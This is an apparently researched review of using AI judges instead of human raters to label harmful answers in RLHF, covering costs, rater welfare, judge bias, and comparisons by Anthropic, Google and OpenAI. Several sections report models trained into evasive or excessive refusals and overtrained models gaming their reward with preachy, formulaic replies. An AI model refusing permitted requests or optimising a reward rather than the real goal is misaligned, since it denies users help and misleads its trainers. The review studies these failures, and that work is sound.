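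The system also used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. At $1 per human label and $0.01 per AI label, the full set of comparisons would have cost $318,000 with only human labels and $137,000 with AI labels for harm. Using AI labels for harm would therefore cut the cost of harm labels by 99% and the total cost of preference labels by 57%.

### When the policy changes

Human labels record what raters preferred under the instructions they had at the time. If the developer changes those instructions, the old labels still train the reward model towards the old policy. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem at OpenAI. In one experiment, some raters favoured answers that gave users at risk of self-harm the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Correcting such a preference often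 means relabelling the data or collecting more.

Bai and colleagues ran into the same problem with their old harm labels, which rewarded evasive refusals. They had since abandoned that standard and told the people comparing the finished models to prefer refusals that gave reasons, but the RLHF model in the comparison had been trained on the old labels.

By contrast, when their constitutional models became too harsh, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, and behaviour seemed to improve. They said they developed the method partly to avoid collecting new human labels whenever they changed the objective.

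Mu and colleagues made the standard easier still to edit. They split their policy into short statements that a grader model could mark true or false, such as whether an answer contains an apology or criticises the user. They then added the results to the ordinary reward:

total reward = r(x, y) + w_1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_N φ_N(x, y)

Here r(x, y) is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is a number based on the grader's probabilities, and its weight w sets how much it counts. There are at most 23 weights for any type of response, and fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Changing a rule still takes some human work, because someone has to check that the grader applies the new wording correctly. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's prompts.

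Another reward model, trained on out-of-date safety labels, had produced a model that refused too often. Adding these rules to that reward model reduced the excessive refusals by 10% and made the resulting model safer.

Old comparisons can keep some of their value after a policy change. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment that relabelled Anthropic's human preference data without changing the prompts or answers. An automated system chose the five most important safety rules for each pair of answers and used them to relabel the pair. A developer who does this avoids paying raters again, but is no longer using pure RLHF.

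#### Time and computing

New human labels take time as well as money. Lambert describes a typical contract as running six weeks, with a delivery each week, and puts the smaller contracts at about $500,000. Buyers use the first batches to refine the instructions and often discard much of that data. They hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, they must book raters weeks ahead.

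Even when the content policy stays the same, developers collect fresh comparisons as the model changes, because reward models are less reliable on answers unlike those in their training data. Meta collected 14 rounds of comparisons for Llama 2. An AI judge can label each new batch without a new labeling contract.

Applying an edited principle still requires computation. In the 2022 method, the model wrote four critiques and four revisions for each of the 182,831 red-team prompts, or about 1.46 million passages. If the model read 1,000 tokens and wrote 200 for each passage, the set would cost about $600 at the July 2026 rates for Qwen-3-32B. The developer must then fit a new reward model and repeat the reinforcement learning, which used about 1.28 million prompts in that study. RLHF also requires both of these steps, so an AI judge mainly saves the wait for raters.

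Some methods need more computation during reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues' grader assesses more than a dozen statements about every answer to a safety prompt, whereas an ordinary reward model gives each answer one score.

### The people who read harmful material

People who label harmful text spend their working hours reading it. The conversations that Ganguli and colleagues collected most often concerned discrimination, hate speech and violence, but some involved child abuse, self-harm or sexual exploitation. The researchers gave reviewers warnings, previews that let them skip a conversation, and a chat channel for talking to one another and to staff. They paid reviewers by the hour because quotas can add to the stress.

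They also asked reviewers how the work made them feel, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "afraid", and some reviewers said they enjoyed the tasks. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the survey was optional and its 49 responses came from 15 people who had more support than most of the project's crowdworkers. It also measured feelings soon after a task, not the effects of months of such work.

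Other researchers treat the risk as real. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that its crowdworkers had regular in-person meetings meant to reduce stress. Their estimated average pay was between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour, roughly twice the local average or more. Hakimi and colleagues cite earlier research on psychological harm to annotators and list avoiding it as an advantage of AI labelling.

An AI judge reduces this exposure but doesn't end it. In the constitutional AI study, crowdworkers still made 8,135 harmlessness comparisons to test the models, about 4% as many as the AI judge made for training. People had also written many of the red-team prompts and read the responses.

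Workers also face insecure employment. 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who had lost work to ChatGPT. She took a job through Mercor writing model answers and criteria for judging them. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled.

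### Whether price matters to large developers

Even $1.8 million may be a minor expense for a company that trains leading models. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that, with engineering and computing included, their dataset cost at least ten times what they paid crowdworkers, so free human labour would have saved them at most a tenth of the total.

Harm labels can also be a small part of the preference data. In Mu and colleagues' human-feedback baseline, safety comparisons made up about 1% of the reward model's training data. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, repeats an estimate that Meta spent around $8 million on preference data for Llama 2. At 1% of that spending, harm labels would have cost $80,000. The two figures come from different companies, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that cheaper harm labels alone would save a large developer little.

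Total spending on human expertise is much larger. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed standards for good work in their fields, and Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Lambert reports that leading developers still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, although AI labels cost a hundredth as much or less. Their willingness to pay suggests that they don't choose between human and AI labels based on price.

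Banerjee and colleagues' results suggest the same, though they concern helpfulness and summaries, not harm. Models trained on AI-generated data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then levelled off. Human data helped little at that budget, since $1,000 bought only 769 examples. At $13,000, it overtook the AI data on helpfulness for two of the three models tested, but it never caught up on summaries. The models were small, and a stronger generator or judge might change the result.

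Expert labels are harder to buy than ordinary ones. Some of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers asked how to build bombs or make methamphetamine, and the researchers did not know whether those workers could tell if the answers would work. More labels at $1 each would not solve that problem. A developer needs a chemist or weapons specialist, who may be expensive and booked for weeks, or an AI judge that knows enough to replace one.

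The price of preference labels can determine whether a small team uses RLHF at all. Lambert says many new projects use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of human preference data, and recommends that beginners try AI feedback first.

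## What people must still supply when a model evaluates itself

When an AI judge chooses the less harmful of two answers, people must still write the prompts that draw out those answers, decide what counts as harm, check how good the judge is, and test the finished model. Because the AI judge's labels are so cheap, these tasks become the main constraint, especially when a developer takes on a harm it hasn't dealt with before.

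### The human work in the 2022 system

The table shows what people and models each contributed to the system that Bai and colleagues built in 2022.

| Ingredient | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts for revisions and comparisons | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | None | 491,142 red-team, 474,300 helpfulness |
| Harmlessness comparisons for training | None | 182,831 |
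| Helpfulness comparisons for training | 135,296 | None |
| Principles | 16 for critique and revision, 16 for comparison | None |
| Worked examples for the model to imitate | A small handwritten set | None |
| Comparisons to test the results | 10,274 for helpfulness, 8,135 for harmlessness | None |

People wrote 23% of the red-team prompts for revisions and comparisons, and about 6% of those in the reinforcement learning stage. A pretrained model wrote the rest after seeing a few examples. This produces many more prompts with little human work, but the examples influence which harms the prompts cover. If no example involved a user growing dependent on a chatbot, the model would have been unlikely to write a prompt about it.

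The principles took far less writing, and adding more of them barely changed how harmless the revisions were. Deciding what they should contain is harder. The researchers chose theirs in what they called a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them for real use.

The researchers also had to test the AI judge before relying on it. They had earlier written and ranked 221 pairs of answers, but large models now picked the better answer well over 90% of the time. As judges improve, people have to write harder tests to find their mistakes, so the researchers wrote 217 more difficult pairs. Most of these concerned subtle harms, and in some an evasive answer was worse than a harmless and helpful one.

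The researchers also used human judgments of harm to measure their results. They scored the revisions with reward models fitted to human labels from earlier work. They trained another model to predict how crowdworkers would rate the harm in a conversation, from 0 to 4, and applied it to 64 hand-picked prompts. For the main results, they collected 18,409 new comparisons from crowdworkers, covering 24 versions of the models. A developer with no earlier RLHF project would have had to collect its own labels to replace the older ones or do without them.

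### How a model can learn from its own judgments

The usual explanation for how a model can learn from its own verdicts, without any knowledge from outside, is that it can often recognise a good answer more reliably than it can produce one. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes self-improvement as any attempt to narrow this gap by using the model as its own verifier. On this account, training brings the model's answers up to a standard it can already recognise, so it has to be a good verifier from the start.

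Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a judge can contribute. They sample many answers from a model, have a judge score them, and give the higher-scoring answers more weight. The generation-verification gap is the resulting improvement:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

Here f is the model that answers, g is the judge, and J is the average quality of the answers. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

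Suppose a model gives 100 answers to red-team prompts, of which 60 are harmless. The judge approves 54 of the harmless answers and 12 of the 40 harmful ones. About 82% of the approved answers are then harmless, a gap of 22 percentage points over the 60% among all answers. If the judge had instead approved 36 of the harmful answers, 60% of the approved answers would be harmless and the gap would be zero. Training on its choices would then teach the model nothing about harm, because the judge would approve 90% of harmless and harmful answers alike.

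The model must also produce answers of varying quality, because a judge can't select a harmless answer that never appears. Constitutional AI helps with this by fine-tuning the model on revised answers before reinforcement learning begins. The model must then learn to reproduce the selected answers, because any failure to do so reduces the gain.

#### Why judging can be easier

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three reasons why a model may be better at judging answers than at producing them. In computational problems such as sudoku, checking a finished solution takes less work than finding one. With facts, a model may be able to confirm a name that it can't recall unaided. In matters of taste, a model may prefer a better writer's work to its own without being able to match it.

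Harm can involve all three. Whether a dose of a drug is dangerous is a factual question, finding a security hole in a program takes computation, and deciding whether a joke demeans someone is partly a matter of taste. The wifi example shows a further reason. Training for helpfulness had taught the model to comply even with requests it could recognise as harmful. That kind of gap should be large and relatively easy to close, which may be why a single revision usually removed most of the harm.

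### Where the gain stops

Song and colleagues found that small models gained nothing from judging their own answers to school mathematics problems under nearly every method of checking, even though they solved some of the problems. Larger models did better, and with a suitable method the gain, as a share of the remaining room for improvement, grew steadily with the computation spent on pretraining.

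Four-by-four sudoku puzzles are also easy to check in principle, but only models with about 70 billion parameters gained noticeably on them. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 9% of the puzzles, and selecting among its answers raised this by 17 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the small models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but little checked sudoku.

On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found a gap of less than one percentage point at every model size. Davidson and colleagues did find a factual gap when they trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them as they learned. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it, but the difference usually closed with more training. Models trained on too little data could neither confirm nor state the facts.

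The two results may differ because the candidate answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues gave the models answers to check, whereas Song and colleagues had each model check answers it had just given, which it may already have been inclined to accept. A judge made from the same model that is being trained is closer to the setup Song and colleagues used.

Davidson and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they asked leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When the web had little on a subject, the models could neither give nor confirm the answer. The same could happen with a harm that first appears after pretraining. If a new street drug is missing from a judge's training text, the judge may miss a dangerous dose in an answer, and the model in training is no more likely to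 avoid giving one.

Changed facts caused a different problem. When the researchers trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models began giving the new answer but still confirmed the old one. The training data included nothing to show that the old answer was now wrong. If medical advice changes, a judge trained on the new guidance might approve both the new advice and the dangerous old advice, unless someone writes a principle that explicitly rejects the old advice.

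Repeating the process doesn't remove these limits. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models' answers also became less varied, perhaps because the judge rejected some rare but correct answers. The gap was larger with a stronger judge and smaller with a stronger answering model, so a fixed judge helps less as the model it trains improves.

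These experiments used questions with a correct answer, and the gap could be larger or smaller for harm. If harm works in a similar way, self-judgment should quickly correct the cases where a model fails to apply what it has learned. The remaining harmful responses would be those the judge rates as acceptable, and finding them would take a better judge or a person.

### Noise and bias

Low agreement between raters shows that human labels are noisy, but these labels can still help correct an AI judge's bias. Noise varies from one label to the next, so it averages out as labels accumulate, while bias pushes every label the same way and does not average out.

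Suppose a user tells an assistant that they prefer its company to their friends'. One answer gently encourages them to see their friends, and the other only offers to keep talking. Let p be the share of people who prefer the first answer. If n people chosen at random each give a label, the share among them will typically miss p by about

√( p(1 − p) / n )

Now suppose an AI judge has a systematic error b, so that its estimate settles at p + b however many judgments it makes. The human labels match the judge when the two errors are equal:

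n = p(1 − p) / b²

If 70% of people prefer the first answer (p = 0.7) and a model judge overestimates that share by ten percentage points (b = 0.1), its estimate will stay at 80% however many more judgments it makes. A sample of 21 people (n = 0.21/0.01) would typically be off by the same ten points, and a larger sample would typically be closer. These numbers are hypothetical. Halving the bias would quadruple the number of people needed to match the judge's accuracy.

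| Judge's systematic error | Human labels with the same typical error, for p = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 5 |
| 10 percentage points | 21 |
| 5 percentage points | 84 |
| 2 percentage points | 525 |
| 1 percentage point | 2,100 |

On a familiar harm, where earlier human labels show that the judge's bias is a point or two, the judge is as informative as hundreds or thousands of human labels. On a new harm, nobody knows the judge's bias, so nobody knows which row of the table applies. A judge that is accurate about insults may still have a large bias about emotional dependence. To detect a bias of ten points with reasonable confidence, a developer needs an estimate with a typical error of about five points, which takes 84 human labels. For 20 new categories that comes to 1,680 labels, a small expense at ordinary rates but a larger one if only specialists can provide them.

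The calculation treats human labels as unbiased, which they often aren't. The crowdworkers whose choices made Anthropic's early models evasive had been asked a question that favoured evasive answers, and ten times as many labels would have had the same bias. Raters also differ in reliability. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models that multiply the score gap between two answers by a number for each rater's reliability. With a gap of two points, a rater with a reliability of 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and a rater with a reliability of 0.25 picks it 62% of the time. A rater's reliability can also vary by topic.

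Pooling everyone's labels can therefore bias the reward model too, and a developer has to decide whose preferences to estimate. A random sample of adults and a sample of people who have been dependent on a chatbot might give different values of p, each correct for its own group.

Twenty-one labels are also too few to train a reward model. It needs comparisons across thousands of different prompts, so an AI judge is useful for producing labels in that volume. The arithmetic supports collecting a modest number of human labels in each category to check the judge.

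### How many human labels a judge can save

If people have to check the judge, it matters how many labels that takes. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) derives a limit for measuring how well a model performs, including on safety tests scored by the share of safe answers.

A high rate of agreement with people doesn't make a judge trustworthy for estimating a model's safety. If a judge agrees with people on 95% of answers, its estimate could still be five points too high or too low. It could overrate one model and underrate another, so without further information it can reliably rank only models that differ by more than ten points, and leading models often differ by less.

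A developer can correct the judge with a small set of answers that people have also scored:

estimate = average judge score on the large set + average of (human score − judge score) on the small set

Say the judge rates 94% of 100,000 answers as safe. On another 1,000 answers, the judge rates 95% as safe and people rate 92%. The correction is minus three points, and the corrected estimate is 91%. Its remaining error comes mostly from the small set. The judge's scores can make each human label go further, by a factor of at most

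1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human scores and the judge's. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method of correction does better when scores are simply pass or fail and the human-scored answers are a random sample. They also proved that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge's rate of agreement with people is no higher than the model's own success rate. In that case the factor is at most two, so the developer needs at least half as many human labels as it would without the judge, even if the AI labels are free and unlimited.

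A judge can reduce the need for human labels by much less than that. For example, a model might answer safely 95% of the time, and a judge might approve 97% of its safe answers and half of its unsafe ones. The judge would agree with people on nearly 95% of answers, mostly because safe answers are so common, but it would miss half of the unsafe answers that a safety test is meant to find. The formula gives a factor of about 1.26, so 1,000 human labels with the judge are as useful as about 1,260 without it.

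In experiments on exam questions and chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues found that pass-or-fail judging reduced the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models of the time judged a far weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities helped a little. The limit is higher when judging is much easier than answering: if the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, it rises from two to 20. The number of human labels a judge can save therefore depends on how much easier judging is than answering, which is also what makes self-improvement possible. This difference is least certain for a harm nobody has studied.

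Training differs from measurement in that a biased judge can still improve a model that starts out much worse than the judge. But one of the results suggests that the bias may become a problem once the model improves on the judge. Suppose several models answer a set of yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right and on some questions where the judge is wrong. The judge will rank these models in reverse order of accuracy, because each additional correct answer disagrees with its own. A reward model fitted to such a judge could likewise penalise a model for recognising a harm that the judge had missed.

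According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), AI judges make systematic errors, but most existing systems either treat a judge's output as the truth or adjust it by rules of thumb. The paper proposes building the judge's error rates into the estimate and letting them vary between kinds of output. People still have to measure those rates. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues point out in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* that this is expensive in fields such as clinical text, where experts have to supply the labels.

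### Sending the hard cases to people

If most comparisons are easy, a developer can leave those to the AI judge and pay people to label only the hard ones. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested a way to find the hard ones. They had GPT-4o label a whole dataset and trained a reward model on its labels. The reward model mostly learns the patterns that run through the labels, so if it scores the answer GPT-4o rejected above the one GPT-4o chose, that label is probably wrong or at least doubtful.

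The researchers ranked all the pairs this way. They reversed the labels that the reward model contradicted most strongly, without human review, and had people label the next most doubtful pairs. They then trained a new reward model on the human labels, each counted four times, and the AI labels that looked most reliable, and repeated the process.

On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4o's labels matched the reference labels 74.7% of the time. With human labels for 6% of the pairs (roughly 9,700 of 161,000), the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on separate test data. On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped much less. In a run that started from a weaker judge and used no human labels, accuracy stayed at about 75% over five rounds, consistent with the limits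 that Song and colleagues found.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The original human labels were so noisy that the researchers trained a reward model on all of them and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, which came to 25% of the harmlessness and helpfulness data and 20% of the summaries. They then treated the resulting labels as correct, both for testing and in place of new human labels. Such labels should be easier for another reward model to predict than people's actual choices. A developer would also get noisier labels from real raters, particularly on hard cases. The saving may well be real, but the experiment doesn't establish that 6% would be enough for a project starting from nothing.

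The method looks for labels that conflict with the general pattern, so it can also miss a judge's consistent errors. This weakness matters more for new harms. If GPT-4o always preferred the answer that encouraged a user's dependence, the reward model would learn that preference and mark those pairs as safe to leave unchecked, so people would rarely check them. Xu and colleagues do have people check a sample of the apparently easy pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. For a dataset of 161,000 pairs, that is at most about 160 labels, or eight for each of 20 kinds of harm.

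Other methods of choosing comparisons have the same difficulty. According to the statistical review, a label is most informative when the reward model is unsure which answer will win. For a given difference between two answers, the information is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the predicted probability that the first wins. This product is 0.25 for an even chance and about 0.01 for a 99% chance, so choosing pairs by this measure yields few human labels where the reward model is confidently wrong. To catch such errors, a developer needs some labels from randomly chosen pairs in every category, including those where the judge is confident.

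### Who defines a new harm

Someone has to recognise that a category of harm exists before anyone can sample it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how this happened for emotional reliance on AI, alongside work on psychosis, mania, suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the resulting update to 3 October 2025, after the model's launch. The company's standard safety tests for new models had not covered emotional reliance, and OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to them.

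The company identified possible harms and wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, which it calls taxonomies. The guide to emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs of an exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. These guides serve much the same purpose as a constitution, but each covers a single subject in more detail.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers for OpenAI, analysed the model's answers, rated their safety and advised on the general approach. Clinicians also confirmed the company's choice to begin with psychosis and mania. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject.

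Some of this knowledge would be hard to get from a general principle. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The recommended answer takes the fear seriously but says clearly that no outside force can do this. An AI judge told to prefer the friendlier answer might choose one that accepts the belief. Once clinicians have explained the difference between sympathising with the user and accepting the belief, a developer can write it down and have a model apply it widely. OpenAI used automated graders in a similar way during testing, to score answers in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about each subject. On emotional reliance, these graders rated the new model's answers as 97% compliant with the company's guide, compared with 50% for the earlier GPT-5 version.

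The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed at a similar rate, although their tasks were different. If every case had a right answer and clinicians made independent mistakes at the same rate, 74% agreement would mean that each was right about 85% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 94% of the time.

Some of the disagreement may instead reflect different professional views of good care, and a majority vote wouldn't show which view was correct. Disagreement among clinicians also limits how precisely anyone can check an AI judge. A judge that agrees with a clinician three times in four does about as well as a second clinician would. OpenAI's 97% measures compliance with the guide, which clinicians might apply differently.

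Finding the conversations is difficult too. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught every one and wrongly flagged 1% of other messages would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. With random sampling, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 messages to find one case.

A single message may also give too little information to reveal a risk. In later work on self-harm and harm to others, OpenAI tried to identify risks that become clear only from subtle signs spread across many messages. An AI judge comparing two replies to the latest message could miss such a risk even with a good principle, so developers also have to decide how much of a user's history the judge should see.

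## Head-to-head tests on familiar harms

Researchers at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each compared models trained with AI feedback on harm against models trained on human labels, and those trained with AI feedback did at least as well. All the tests used kinds of harm that the developers already knew about. It is less clear why AI feedback worked, because each result has more than one possible explanation.

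### Anthropic's 2022 comparison

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and choose between their answers to each message. The workers judged helpfulness in some conversations and harmlessness in others. The main results are for models with 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

The researchers converted the workers' choices into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. If model A leads model B by d points, the chance that a worker prefers A's answer is

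P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means that workers prefer the higher-scoring model 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 means 76%. The same curve relates reward model scores to workers' choices, but in different units. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one point of reward model score equals about 174 Elo points. Only the differences between Elo scores are meaningful.

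The finished constitutional models ranked first on harmlessness, with a significant lead. The pure RLHF model came second, the model that had only learned from its own revisions came third, and the model trained by RLHF for helpfulness alone came last. The constitutional method therefore beat human labels only after reinforcement learning with the AI judge's labels.

A model can look harmless by refusing to help, so Bai and colleagues also plotted harmlessness against helpfulness at successive points in training. At any level of helpfulness, the constitutional models were less harmful than the RLHF models. The constitutional model trained with a judge that wrote out its reasoning was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained with a judge that did not.

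All the models were trained on the same prompts during reinforcement learning, but the constitutional models started from the model fine-tuned on revisions, while the RLHF models started from a plain pretrained model. The comparison therefore tests the whole constitutional method, including the revisions, rather than AI labels alone. Lee and colleagues later gave this as a reason for their own study, saying that the 2022 work had not directly compared human and AI feedback.

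### The change in instructions

The raters' instructions also changed between training and testing. The pure RLHF model had learned from labels that rewarded curt refusals, but the workers who tested it were told to prefer reasoned refusals when two answers were equally harmless. This change favoured the constitutional model, which was almost never evasive.

Anthropic also used different workers for the two tasks, gathering the training labels mainly through the platforms Upwork and MTurk but running the tests with workers from Surge AI.

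The new instructions alone could give the constitutional model a lead. Suppose the two models are equally harmless, but in 30% of comparisons the RLHF model is evasive and the constitutional model isn't. If workers always follow the instructions in those cases and otherwise choose at random, they will prefer the constitutional model 65% of the time, a lead of about 108 Elo points. The 30% is hypothetical, since Bai and colleagues did not report how often evasiveness decided a comparison.

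Predicted harm ratings for 64 held-out red-team prompts, averaged over 256 answers to each, give some idea of the effect. A model predicted these ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, after training on ratings of how far a worker had succeeded in getting an assistant to produce something harmful. That criterion did not penalise bare refusals.

On this scale, both the pure RLHF model and the constitutional models became steadily less harmful as training went on. But in the crowdworkers' comparisons, the pure RLHF model's harmlessness score fell in the later stages of training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model was growing more evasive and that workers were marking it down for this. If so, at least part of its Elo deficit came from how it refused. The 0-to-4 scores are also limited, because workers may have used the scale differently from one another and 64 prompts cover few kinds of harm.

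Anthropic's way of collecting human labels may have put the RLHF model at a further disadvantage. Workers picked the more harmful answer and the conversation continued from there, so red-team conversations tended to get worse as they went on. The researchers had wanted to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but they thought this design was probably poor for teaching good behaviour and advised others to continue from the better answer. A developer who followed that advice and used instructions that discouraged evasion might have trained a stronger RLHF model than the one in the comparison.

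### Overtraining

But the constitutional models gave harsh or formulaic replies when reinforcement learning went on too long. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, an overtrained model rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

Bai and colleagues describe this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Condemning a wrong and comforting the user are each reasonable in some conversations. Training with a reward model that scores both highly will push the model to do both whether or not the question calls for them.

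RLHF has the same weakness, which shows up as evasive answers. In Anthropic's earlier test with two reward models, the scores began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples. A comparison between two finished models can therefore depend on when each developer stopped training. Bai and colleagues reduced this risk by testing 24 snapshots from different points in training.

Overtraining also makes the harmlessness scores less informative. Crowdworkers told to reward refusals that include an explanation may rate a preachy refusal above a short, polite one, although many users would prefer the short one.

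### Google's comparison of the labels

Lee and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the labels' source. They took one set of prompts and answer pairs, and used the original human labels for one model and an AI judge's labels for the other. Both models began as the same small version of Google's PaLM 2 and went through the same kind of reward modelling and reinforcement learning. The method used no revisions or constitution. For harm, the researchers asked the judge only which answer was more harmful and gave it two worked examples, about embezzlement and ransomware.

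The human labels came from Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness data, so they included the old preference for evasive answers. Lee and colleagues had found that many answers were equally safe and hard to rank, so they asked people to rate each answer separately as harmless or harmful, which this time didn't penalise evasiveness. The evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless for the model trained on AI labels, 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. The model trained on AI labels therefore had a harmful answer rate of 12%, half that of the model trained on human labels.

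AI and human labels worked about equally well on the other two tasks, helpful dialogue and summarising Reddit posts. The table shows these results and figures corrected for length.

| Comparison | Measure | As rated | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, AI labels against starting model | Win rate | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries, human labels against starting model | Win rate | 73% | 61% |
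| Summaries, AI labels against human labels | Win rate | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue, AI labels against starting model | Win rate | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, human labels against starting model | Win rate | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, AI labels against human labels | Win rate | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless dialogue, starting model | Harmless answers | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue, human labels | Harmless answers | 76% | 78% |
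| Harmless dialogue, AI labels | Harmless answers | 88% | 91% |

People tend to prefer longer answers, and both kinds of training made summaries about a fifth longer. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues used a statistical model of how length affected the ratings to estimate the results for answers of equal length. The correction removed much of the gain in summaries from either kind of training. For harm, the advantage of AI labels grew slightly, from 12 points to 13, so length doesn't explain it.

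Evasion might explain the 88% harmlessness rate. An evaluator who is asked only whether an answer is harmful will pass a model that refuses everything. Lee and colleagues trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and they did not report how useful the harmless ones were. Their result is therefore not evidence of less harm at a given level of helpfulness, which Bai and colleagues set out to measure.

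Combining human and AI labels brought no benefit. A model trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers tried this only on summaries, where the two kinds of labels already worked equally well, so the result provides little evidence about harm. They suggested other ways to combine the labels, such as training first on AI labels and then collecting human labels on the improved model's answers.

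### Why agreement with people can mislead

Lee and colleagues found that the harmlessness reward model trained on AI labels produced a more harmless model than the one trained on human labels, even though it agreed with human raters less often. On human choices that neither reward model had seen in training, the one trained on AI labels picked the same answer as the human rater 69.7% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the one trained on human labels.

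The gap is small, and the test favoured human labels. The unseen choices came from the same dataset as the human training labels, so a reward model could score well by learning those raters' habits, including their mistakes. The low agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers suggests that the labels were also noisy. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers don't report how often their raters agreed. Without that figure, nobody can tell how high a perfect reward model would score.

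A made-up example shows how the better reward model can come out behind. Suppose raters identify the less harmful answer 75% of the time.

| | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the less harmful answer | 85% | 90% |
| Is wrong on the same pair as the rater | 6% | 2.5% |
| Agrees with the rater | 72% | 70% |

The reward model in the second column judges harm better, but it agrees with raters less often because it shares fewer of their errors. The model in the first column has learned some of those errors, and repeating them raises its agreement with the raters.

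Lee and colleagues saw a similar reversal when every label came from an AI judge. For summaries, they gave the judge either a simple instruction or a detailed one that asked for reasoning. The simple instruction led to a reward model that matched human choices 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the detailed one. But evaluators preferred the summaries of the model trained with the detailed instruction 59% of the time. Lee and colleagues concluded that the only reliable test of a reward model is to train with it and have people evaluate the result.

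The AI judge's soft labels may also have helped, because the human labels recorded only which response was preferred. A developer could test this by collecting several human labels for each pair and training on the share that favored each response.

The harm labels in these two studies were consistently biased toward evasive refusals, so they don't fit well with surveys' frequent description of human feedback as noisy but unbiased. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), for example, calls human feedback "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback the reverse.

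### OpenAI's test with detailed rules

Mu and colleagues compared human safety labels with their own method, in which a grader model checks each answer against specific rules. They scored the trained models on both safety and usefulness, because a model can fail by helping with a dangerous request or by refusing a harmless one. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × safety × usefulness / (safety + usefulness)

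The model trained with AI-graded rules scored 97.1, and the one trained on human safety labels scored 91.7. A model trained only to be helpful, with no safety data, also outscored the model trained on human labels, with 95.8.

Mu and colleagues report that the rules and the human labels gave comparable safety. The rules scored higher because they led to far fewer unnecessary refusals. A safer model can score lower if it refuses too many harmless requests. For example, a model that handles every dangerous request safely but refuses 15% of harmless ones would score 91.9, below the 95.8 of a model that mishandles 8% of dangerous requests but never refuses a harmless one.

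The researchers blame vague instructions for much of this excess caution. When guidelines leave gaps, raters fall back on their own views, and the model learns to be overcautious or judgmental. Something similar happened with Anthropic's crowdworkers. Mu and colleagues make a related criticism of constitutional AI, saying that principles such as choosing the less harmful answer give the judge too much discretion.

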